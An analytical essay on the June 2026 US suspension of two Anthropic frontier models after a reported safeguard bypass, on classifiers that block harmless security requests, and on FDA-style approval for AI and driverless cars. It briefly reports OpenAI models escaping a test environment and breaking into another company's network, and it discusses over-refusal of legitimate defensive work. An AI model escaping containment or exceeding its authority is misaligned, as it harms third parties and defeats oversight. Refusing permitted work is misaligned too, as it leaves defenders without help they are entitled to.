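Utah limits its prescribing programs to lists of drugs, so officials know roughly what can go wrong. No such list exists for a frontier model, because the same system can help a student with an essay and find security flaws in a bank's software. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after the AI company Anthropic released them. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Officials feared misuse that could have harmed a great many people, but they did not publish their evidence. Nobody appears to have estimated the harm to people who lost access to the models.

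### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was released to the public on June 9 with the company's strictest protections yet against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organizations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

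On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

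Two weeks later, Lutnick let what he called "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under the controls. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 came back the next day.

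By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious bypasses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard.

### Two accounts of the risk

Lutnick's letter gave a reason for the order but little detail. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. A member of Congress asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler replied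 that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that a letter of this kind needs no review by other departments.

A government can have fair reasons to act this way. The evidence may be secret, and publishing the details of a bypass could help others repeat it. Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but an attacker will still know about any security flaws they have already used the model to find.

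Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the flaws Fable 5 found were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. Anthropic's June 30 post added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tested on that task, some of them much weaker, could produce the same demonstration.

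Much of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had a product to restore and was preparing to go public. The government did not release its letter, although reporters obtained it. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's own AI testers consider both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5's release. Those statements are hard to reconcile with Kessler's, unless his department was worried more about who might obtain the models than about how well the safeguards worked.

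Anthropic and the government were also already in conflict. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That history is grounds to suspect retaliation, but it does not show that the technical concern was false. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If the report is right, the government sought a voluntary withdrawal before it issued the order.

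In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the worrying capability was unique to these models and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. The answers would settle most of the matter.

### What the lost use was worth

Wrongly releasing the model could have led to attacks on hospitals, banks or power grids, harming people who had never used it. If it was wrongly withheld, people lost a better tool, including those who would have used it to find and fix flaws before attackers did.

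Withholding a system rarely has visible victims, but this withdrawal did. Customers noticed within hours, and by that Sunday more than 80 security executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. If officials had blocked Fable 5 before June 9, few customers would have known what they had lost. The most serious harm was still statistical. If a company is broken into because nobody found a flaw during those 18 days, it will probably never connect the break-in with the order.

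Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports complaints from the industry but does not quantify the loss, and neither do Anthropic's two statements or the letters from Congress. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg that defenders have limited time to strengthen their systems before attackers make full use of such models, and that the order shortened that time.

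As with a delayed drug, an estimate of the loss would have to compare the new product with the next best one people could use. Anthropic's main argument was that older models could find the same flaws. If so, the bypass added little danger, but defenders doing that kind of work also lost little. The larger loss was probably Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. More than 150 organizations had recently gained access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg.

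Suppose that each of 150 organizations lost $20,000 worth of protection a day for the 14 days before Mythos 5 began to return. The total is

150 × $20,000 × 14 = $42 million.

Assuming the feared attack would have done $10 billion of damage, the suspension was worthwhile if it cut the chance of the attack by more than 0.42 percentage points, or about 1 in 240. For a regulator who gives harm from the model an error weight of 5, a reduction of about 1 in 1,200 would be enough.

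The order should be judged by how much leaving these two models available would have increased the chance of harm. If Anthropic is right that other models offered the same help, the increase was close to zero, and no plausible error weight would justify the order. If officials knew that a foreign intelligence service was about to gain the full abilities of Mythos 5, even a weight of 1 might justify it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about facts that the public does not have.

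### Safeguards that refuse harmless requests

Stricter safeguards also withhold a model, but only for the requests they block. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

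The threshold formula for uncertain cases also applies to single requests. If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the company should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly all the requests it blocks will be harmless.

Suppose 100 of every million requests about computer security are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest lets 5 harmful requests through and refuses about 20,000 harmless ones. A stricter version that catches 99 percent and wrongly blocks 4 percent lets 1 harmful request through and refuses about 40,000 harmless ones. For each additional harmful request it stops, the stricter version refuses about 5,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the harmful request would have led to a serious attack, but may not be if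 the attacker could get the same answer from another model.

Puresource News reports that at least 95 percent of early Fable 5 sessions had no blocked requests. When a classifier blocks a request, it goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. Anthropic admits that the classifier it added in June flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but gives no figure for the increase.

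An average can hide the refusals that matter most. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, although nobody had told them to. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five Democratic senators say that the victim had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models kept refusing to help. A classifier can mistake someone studying an attack for someone preparing one. Giving known defenders a model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, reduces this error, but only for organizations approved before the attack begins.

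### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, has said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether that could work. Carpenter is the political scientist who explained the FDA's caution by its concern for its reputation. He and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go further.

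By that definition, the June order was a veto without the required testing. This matters because companies test more when they know a decision depends on the results. A company that does not know why officials stopped its product cannot tell what to test next, and may try to please them instead.

The first difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise is deciding what the regulator approves. For a drug, the regulator approves the molecule. But other companies can change an AI model's behavior by training it further or connecting it to other software, and each change can alter the risk. Fable 5 complicates this further because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 and returned with a new classifier. Approving the underlying model would not settle whether Fable 5 is safe, while approving the model together with its safeguards might require a new review whenever the safeguards change.

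The harms are also much less certain. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and have decades of statistics on how often it occurs and how it ends. For AI, experts may be able to list possible harms but not estimate their probabilities, and there may be harms that nobody has imagined. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly try what they can think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

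A regulator without a probability may base its decision on the worst case. Carpenter and Ezell argue that an exercise that ends in an imagined catastrophe does not by itself justify the strictest rule, and that the analysis should include how people would react to the danger.

They also say that drug regulation is a poor fit for risks that can spread. A drug's side effects fall mostly on a patient who agreed to take it, whereas a cyberattack harms people who never agreed to the risk, and the user may intend that harm. A survey of users' preferences, like the one that set a threshold for heart devices, would therefore leave out most of the people at risk. A trial would not help much either, because it cannot show what a determined attacker will try next year.

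Finally, thieves can steal a model before its release, whereas a failed drug sits on a shelf. The OpenAI incident in July happened during testing, so requiring approval before release would not have prevented it. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether some kinds of development should also require regulators' approval.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a few companies may be able to do it, which would make them easier to supervise. But supervision takes people, and even the FDA struggles to enforce companies' promises. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. Anthropic's commitments of June 30 are voluntary, so the government has even less power to enforce them.

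### Limits on capability and limits on harm

Developers' policies mostly use capability thresholds. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards before release. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed basing these on risk thresholds. A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to be the direct basis for release decisions, so they recommended using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds.

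Neither kind of threshold reflects a model's benefits unless the people who set it allowed for them. Suppose a regulator limits the expected damage from misuse to $1 billion a year. A model that would add $0.9 billion of damage and prevent $0.1 billion passes. A model that would add $1.5 billion and prevent $5 billion by helping defenders fails, although it does more good than harm at any error weight up to 3.3. A fixed limit makes sense for a harm that no benefit could outweigh, such as an engineered pandemic. It is harder to justify for ordinary cyberattacks, where the same skill helps both attackers and defenders.

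The baseline matters as much as it does for cars. Anterola, Ball and colleagues measure misuse against a world without AI, so they would count all the help a model gives an attacker, while Anthropic counts only what a bypass adds to existing tools. With partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic is drafting a scale that scores a bypass by how much it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use in an attack. A shared scale would have helped in June, when the government and the company had no common way to describe the report's severity. But the draft scale doesn't count what users lose when a company or government responds to a bypass.

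Counting only the added danger has another weakness. If five releases in a row each raise expected damage by 10 percent over the one before, the total rises by 61 percent, yet every company can truthfully say its own model changed little. A regulator who judges single releases this way therefore needs a separate limit on the total.

### The argument over approval before release

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against approval by citing the FDA's delays with beta blockers and the "invisible graveyard". It argues that any safety evaluation must count delayed benefits, such as faster diagnosis and better-protected hospitals. It notes that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months.

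The principle is sound, but comparing the timelines exaggerates the problem, because most of a drug's 10 to 15 years goes into research and trials. A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is 7 to 10 percent of a model's life by Out of Control's figures. A delay that long matters, especially if every later model also arrives a month late, but it is much shorter than the decade or more a drug takes.

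The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, sees more to learn from the FDA, mainly because approval makes companies check whether their products are harmful and whether they work before the public uses them. It also warns that certification can become a box-ticking exercise and that the industry could capture the agency. It cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. That poll came before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what people want now.

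The Cato Institute opposes an FDA for AI, but thinks the government has created something similar and in some ways worse. The FDA must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private under unpublished standards. Cato wants Congress to define the government's powers and limit them to significant risks.

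Kessler's testimony supports part of this criticism. He told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. A developer who hears that is unlikely to see the system as voluntary. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios reports that the company called the government's reviews unsustainable.

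In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes an agency, created by law, to review the security risks of frontier models. It would have its own emergency powers, protections against industry influence, and a way for allied countries to recognize one another's reviews. Rasser answers the fear that companies would capture such an agency by arguing that the present system is already open to capture, because in June the outcome depended on one company's unverified claims about another's product. This reply is strong if Amazon's report was decisive, which Kessler disputes. Rasser's call for proportionate remedies is persuasive either way, because an order confined to computer security tasks, or to Fable 5 alone, would have harmed defenders much less.

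Congress may give the government a clearer power to block releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most capable models. The bill would override state AI laws, let the government stop the release of models it judged unsafe, and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

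Under the draft, a company could challenge a block in federal court. Anthropic had no clear way to do this quickly in June. But a court that considered only whether a model is unsafe would have no more reason to weigh the use lost to a block than California's DMV had when it barred Waymo from freeways. The bill might not cover a case like Fable 5, because Cruz has described the talks as concerning biological and nuclear threats, and the June dispute was about computer security.

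## Whether a safety case should weigh errors as the public does

A court or agency that asks only whether a system is unsafe ignores the people the system would have helped. A developer could include them in the safety case, but someone would have to decide how heavily the deaths a machine causes should count against the deaths it prevents. Most people give the machine's errors extra weight, between just over 1 and about 5 in the experiments. This weight is a poor choice for a safety case because part of it probably comes from a mental shortcut, and most of the concerns behind the rest have better remedies than keeping a safer machine off the road. A public backlash could still end a useful technology, so a developer should estimate that risk separately.

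### Counting every death once

Psychologists call the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act "omission bias". Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) described cases in which the act and the omission matched in intention, knowledge and outcome, and acting took hardly more effort than doing nothing. Many people still judged the act worse. The researchers called this a bias because they had assumed from the start that acts and omissions in such cases are morally equal, so their results can't settle whether people are wrong.

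The choices people made in a 2003 experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff are harder to defend as good judgment. Participants chose between two cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2 percent chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1 percent chance, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although it nearly doubled their risk. When the choice was simply between a 2 percent risk and a 1.01 percent risk, people chose the lower one. Fairness and consent cannot explain the preference for the first car, because the person choosing the risk would also bear it.

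The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, argues that people use moral rules of thumb that sometimes produce errors, and that we can recognize those errors without agreeing on a moral theory. The rule "do not cause a death" works well in daily life, where people who kill are usually more malicious than people who fail to help, but it works badly for an official who has to compare two death rates.

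Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) argue that governments have even less excuse for the distinction. They were writing about the death penalty and assumed, for the sake of argument, that each execution deters about 18 murders, which other scholars dispute. They argue that a government always has some rules in force, so it cannot claim to have done nothing if it picks the rules under which more people die. They also think it makes no moral difference that nobody can name the victims beforehand. Their argument is easier to accept for cars than for executions, because a regulator who licenses a robotaxi does not intend to kill anyone.

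Several writers have applied the "invisible graveyard" from the dispute over drugs to cars. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), point to more than 278,000 American road deaths from 2018 to 2024, after two bills on driverless cars failed in Congress. They concede that the bills' opponents are not to blame for all of those deaths, and the share they are to blame for is in fact very small. If driverless cars had done 1 percent of American driving in all seven years and been 85 percent safer than people, they would have prevented about 2,400 deaths. In 2024 Waymo's cars did about a thousandth of 1 percent of American driving.

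In a column from AIER, a free-market institute, the author supposes that driverless cars would cut annual deaths from 42,000 to 41,000, and concludes that regulators who held them back for not being perfectly safe would kill a thousand people a year. The author says the numbers are only an illustration, but the calculation still assumes that the cars would take over all driving at once. In *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, De Rugy (2026) describes a woman in Los Angeles who gets home this year and never learns that a robotaxi saved her. De Rugy is more careful with the evidence than the column's author, and admits that Waymo's figures cover only mapped city streets and rest on few serious crashes.

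William Widen, the law professor who wants computer drivers to owe a duty of care, answered this kind of argument in 2021 in JURIST's *Autonomous Vehicles, COVID Vaccines & The Narrative of Exceptions*. He argued that the FDA had trial results for Covid vaccines and a standard for judging them, while nobody had agreed on how to measure the safety of a driverless car. Vaccines also had no good substitute, whereas lower speed limits were a proven way to save lives on the road. Waymo's record has since weakened the objection about evidence, at least for injuries on city streets. The option of lowering speed limits is not a reason to hold back a safer car, because a government can lower them and also allow the car.

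*The Omission Strategy* proposes that people choose omissions because others will judge them less harshly. An official who delays a good product may therefore understand the numbers and still prefer the error that nobody will blame on them. Training officials to recognize omission bias might help if it were only a mistake, but if they are avoiding blame, the remedy would be to publish an estimate of the harm of each delay, so that withholding a product also carries some blame.

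### What a death count leaves out

The psychologist Paul Slovic found that experts and the public meant different things by "risk." Experts' ratings mostly followed the number of deaths a year. Other people also cared whether they could control a danger, whether it was new, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether those who bore the risk also got the benefit. Slovic thought there was wisdom as well as error in the public's view. He also observed that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm because people take it as a sign of worse to come. That reaction is sensible when a robotaxi crash may reveal a fault in every car in the fleet.

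Jack Stilgoe of University College London made a similar case in his 2018 article *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Elon Musk had told a journalist to "do the math", claiming that Tesla's Autopilot would have saved about half a million lives a year if every car in the world had it. Stilgoe replied that this arithmetic leaves out legitimate concerns: people have to trust a complex, centralized system they do not control, and the benefits may go mostly to those who are already well off. He noted that when an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause and try to prevent a repeat, rather than dismissing the crash because flying is safer than driving.

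They could not fully do that after Joshua Brown died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016. The data showed the car had failed to detect a truck, but not why. Stilgoe wanted the law to require companies to share such data rather than leave it to their goodwill. He also reported a proposal by two philosophers, David Danks and Alex John London, for an agency like the FDA that would test driverless cars before release and monitor them afterward.

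The libertarian magazine Reason attacked this idea, which it credited to Stilgoe himself, in *Regulating Self-Driving Cars Like Pharmaceuticals Is a Really Stupid Idea*. It argued that delay would kill more people and that lawsuits could deal with any harm. On fairness, it cited an estimate that shared driverless fleets could cut a family's transportation costs by up to 75 percent. That would help poor families most, since they spend about 16 percent of their earnings on transportation, compared with about 8 percent for rich families. This is a fair reply to Stilgoe if the forecast savings arrive.

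Reason also argued that early regulation of cars might have kept people in more dangerous horse-drawn carriages for longer. A car trade magazine counted 302 people killed by motor vehicles and 170 killed by horses in New York City in 1913. If motor vehicles did two-thirds of the travel, as the magazine estimated for the whole state, they killed about 11 percent fewer people per mile than horses did. This evidence is thin, and the magazine had an interest in favoring cars. Reason's conclusion that conventional cars "didn't need federal regulation" has even weaker support. Even Frazier and Thierer, who also dislike overcautious rules, credit some auto safety regulations with reducing deaths.

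If the public's extra weight reflects concerns like Stilgoe's, a single number is a bad way to express it. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. One driverless fleet would kill 50 occupants and 10 pedestrians, and a second would kill 30 of each. Both would cause 60 deaths, so any flat error weight treats them alike. But the first fleet makes both groups safer, while the second prevents 50 occupant deaths and adds 10 pedestrian deaths. Anyone who counts an added pedestrian death as more than five prevented occupant deaths should reject the second fleet. Separate limits for each group would stop that fleet and allow the first.

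Consent raises a similar problem. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, accept that testing on public roads puts people at risk who never agreed to it, unlike patients in a drug trial. They think an agency with the power to halt a test would partly make up for this. However, pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. Their lack of consent is a reason to limit the risk anyone may impose on them, so it favors whichever driver is less likely to hit them.

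Most of the other concerns call for remedies other than a lower crash rate. Victims who want someone held responsible need a company that is clearly liable and has to release its data. Halving a fleet's crashes doesn't help a family find out why theirs happened. If a regulator kept a fleet that was already safer than human drivers off the road until it was four times as safe, more people would therefore die in the meantime, and victims still might not be able to hold anyone responsible.

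### Whether a ban causes harm

Many philosophers hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* uses a standard example in which you can reach five drowning people in time only by driving over an injured man in the road. Most people think you must let the five drown. The paper argues that the same constraint applies to a police officer on duty, and therefore to the state. Against Sunstein and Vermeule, it argues that although a government has to choose some policy, this does not mean it causes every death it could have prevented.

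Even if that is right, a regulator that forbids a safer car does more than fail to help, because it stops a company from offering the car and passengers from riding in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses several cases in which someone stops help from reaching a person in danger. In one, a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to have killed the jumper. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save a starving village, and he cancels the gift. He seems only to have let the villagers die.

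The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains the difference partly by who provided the help. The man canceled his own gift, but the enemy pulled away a net that someone else had provided. The cars do not belong to the regulator, so a ban is closer to pulling away the net. The comparison fits suspending a running service better than refusing to license cars that nobody has used yet. Philosophers disagree about such cases, and some put them in a third category between causing harm and allowing it. But a regulator can't assume that a ban merely allows harm.

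*Doing, Allowing, and the State* contains a better defense of the regulator. States restrict how people may protect themselves, for instance by limiting the use of force, and some people come to harm as a result. The paper argues that the state does not wrong them if the restriction is fair and makes everyone more secure. A rule that companies must prove their cars safe before release could meet that test, since without it people would face many bad cars as well as a few good ones. But this defense works only while the evidence is uncertain. Once the regulator knows that a car would make everyone safer, the restriction no longer protects anybody. So the defense can support giving extra weight to the loss from a mistaken release, but not to every death caused by a car known to save lives.

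Someone who drives to work puts other people at risk through their own actions. If they take a robotaxi instead, one source of harm replaces another, so the choice is not between killing and letting die. This reply is much weaker in medicine. A disease would have killed its victims without anyone else acting, so a company whose program prescribes the wrong drug causes harm in a way that a company that never released the program does not. The developer may therefore have a reason to hold back that the regulator does not share, because the regulator only permits or forbids the release.

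### Planning for a backlash

In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*, London said in 2017 that the benefits of driverless cars "won't be realized unless the public has credible assurance" of their safety. Stilgoe warned that a crash could endanger the whole technology if the public had no confidence in it. Someone who gives every death equal weight can accept this argument, because more people will die if a backlash ends a technology that saves lives.

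Suppose that driverless cars would save 40 lives a year for two years and 80 a year after that. Over ten years, releasing them now saves 2 × 40 + 8 × 80 = 720 lives. If regulators wait two years while testing improves the cars just as much, the cars save 8 × 80 = 640. But if a backlash ends early release after one year, it saves only 40. Let q be the chance of that. Early release saves more lives on average if

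720 − 680q > 640,

which means that q must be below about 12 percent. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change | Saved by early release without a backlash | Saved by waiting | Early release is better if the chance of backlash is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 640 | 12% |
| Cars improve only through use, so they save 40 a year for two years whenever they start | 720 | 560 | 24% |
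| Waiting still leaves a 10% chance of backlash in the first year of service | 720 | 584 | 20% |
| A backlash lasts three years, and testing continues | 720 | 640 | 40% |
| Lives saved rise by 40 every year after release | 2,200 | 1,440 | 35% |
| The count covers 20 years instead of ten | 1,520 | 1,440 | 5% |

The row in which the number of lives saved keeps rising is closest to RAND's model, where the head start in adoption matters most. Counting 20 years favors waiting because the longer the technology would have been useful, the more benefit a permanent backlash destroys. But few bans last 20 years, and a temporary one does far less damage.

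Waiting also reduces the number of deaths that could set off a backlash. If human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year, cars that save 40 lives would cause 60 deaths, and cars that save 80 would cause 20. If each death in the first year of service has the same chance of ending the program, early release is better when that chance is below about 1 in 330.

Nobody has measured these chances. The deaths and injuries so far have ended only particular companies' programs. Uber sold its self-driving division after the Tempe crash, and Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again, but Waymo kept going after both. Counting California's freeway ban, there have been three major scares, and none ended the technology. This is weak evidence that the risk is small. If each scare had a 12 percent chance of ending driverless cars, there would still be a 68 percent chance that none of them did.

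A developer whose program would probably not survive a serious crash has good reason to delay deployment, even if its cars already save lives. A regulator loses much less when one company fails, provided that passengers can switch to another, so it should worry more about operators who damage trust in all operators. London and Danks point out that cheap, unreliable cars could win customers on price and then make people distrust the whole market, so excluding them protects the better companies too.

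A possible backlash can justify a delay or a small initial deployment, but never a permanent ban on a safer machine. At worst, a backlash leaves people without the technology, which a ban does immediately. Officials should also be slow to give in to threats of outrage, or any organized group could use them to stop a product. Being honest with officials can reduce the risk of a backlash without delaying deployment. Cruise's suspension followed both a severe injury and a dispute about what the company had told officials.

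### What a safety case could contain

London and Danks describe much of the regulatory process that such a safety case would need. The agency they propose would approve a combination of hardware, software and conditions of use, so a delivery truck approved for a few fixed routes would need a new review before it could drive throughout a city. The agency would widen approval in stages, and it could see all the test data and order changes after release. London and Danks admit that this would slow some development but judge, without estimating either, that the benefits would probably outweigh the delay.

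A developer could add that estimate to the safety case. Suppose a company wants to start a service in a new city, where its roughly 200 robotaxis would drive 10 million miles a year. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the robotaxis have 0.67. The harm of withholding the service for a year depends on what its passengers would do otherwise.

| Assumption | Injury crashes without the service | Injury crashes with it | Highest error weight at which it passes |
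|---|---|---|---|
| Every mile replaces a mile of human driving | 38 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Half the miles carry no passenger | 19 | 7 | 2.8 |
| A third of passengers would also have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home | 13 | 7 | 1.9 |

The last row slightly understates the benefit because it assumes buses and walking carry no risk. Even so, the estimated benefit falls from 31 injury crashes prevented to 6 without any change in how the cars drive. The developer should report the whole range and include the uncertainty in both crash rates. It should list any deaths from a delay in nationwide adoption separately, since they depend on a forecast that nobody can check for years.

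The last column makes the error weight explicit without asking the developer to choose it. A reader who counts a machine-caused injury twice can see that the service passes in two rows and fails in the third. The regulator should publish the weight it used and its reasons. It would be odd to demand less openness about this weight than about other value choices. Danks and London, in *How Driverless Cars Think* (Issues in Science and Technology), note that a car cannot always both drive as safely as possible and obey the law, because when other drivers are speeding, the safest course may be to speed too. They want developers to tell the public which value they chose.

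The equal weight of 1 is the best starting point when the rates are known. Anyone who wants a higher weight should have to state the concern behind it and explain why liability, disclosure or a limit on pedestrian deaths would not address that concern with fewer drawbacks. A regulator can still demand strong evidence when a mistaken release would be hard to reverse.

The safety case should also cover staged release and its effect on the chance of backlash. Suppose that, in the version of the earlier example where cars improve only through use, full release has a 20 percent chance of backlash. Full release then saves 584 lives on average, and waiting saves 560. Running a fleet a tenth of the size for two years before full release saves 648 if there is no backlash. If the small fleet's chance of backlash is also a tenth as large, or 2 percent, the average is 635. But one shocking crash can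 cause a backlash, however small the fleet. If the small fleet's chance of backlash is half that of full release, or 10 percent, starting small saves no more lives on average than full release.

The developer and the regulator should agree on stopping rules before the first car goes out, while neither has a crash to explain. For the service above, one rule might be to pause at the seventh injury crash within 3 million miles. That rule would stop a fleet as safe as Waymo's about 0.5 percent of the time, and one no safer than human drivers 93 percent of the time. A second rule should cover repeated faults that have not yet hurt anyone, such as entering closed lanes. The rules should also state what happens after a single death. An immediate investigation is reasonable, but automatically ending the service would reintroduce the public's weighting of errors.

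Disclosure needs a deadline too, so a company could commit to giving the regulator the complete recording of any injury crash within a day, and accept suspension if it leaves something out. Danks and London would also require developers to explain why their tests resemble real use, because a count of miles without an accident is little evidence of how the cars will perform on streets where they have never driven.

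### Who should check the benefits

Once the harm of withholding counts toward approval, developers have a reason to exaggerate it. Musk made his claim about half a million lives while his company was selling Autopilot, software that Tesla itself said was in a "public beta phase". Widen accuses the industry of presenting road deaths as a health emergency to win looser rules. He also describes a common argument that human error causes about 94 percent of road deaths and that driverless cars might eliminate these deaths. They could eliminate that full share only if they made no fatal errors of their own.

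Some people already distrust what the companies say. In *About Those Driverless Cars and the Political Power Play Behind Them* (Dorf on Law), the law professor Neil Buchanan attributes Waymo's approvals to its money and calls its cars a public safety nightmare. He offers no crash data, and Waymo's injury record is strong evidence against the safety charge. But his suspicion would be more reasonable if the company's own estimate of lives saved were enough to get a license.

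Opponents have interests too. De Rugy cites a study finding that 78 percent of the organizations opposing driverless cars are labor unions, though its author admits that its measures are imperfect. She attributes the unions' opposition to fear of job losses. A union that fears for drivers' jobs has as much reason to play down the benefits as a developer has to inflate them, so a public hearing between the two will not produce a reliable estimate of those benefits.

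The regulator should therefore hold claims about benefits to the same standard as claims about safety. The AI Now Institute (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A developer that must prove a benefit will likewise ask passengers how they would otherwise have traveled. The regulator should choose the outside reviewers, even if the developer pays them, and give them the mileage and trip records. A year later, it should compare the predicted benefit with the actual one and discount the next estimate from any developer that was far too optimistic.

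Reviewers can do this for cars because crashes are common enough to count. The benefits of frontier models are often as uncertain as the harms that Carpenter (2024) discusses. A developer who argues that nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe should not confidently estimate how many lives its model will save.
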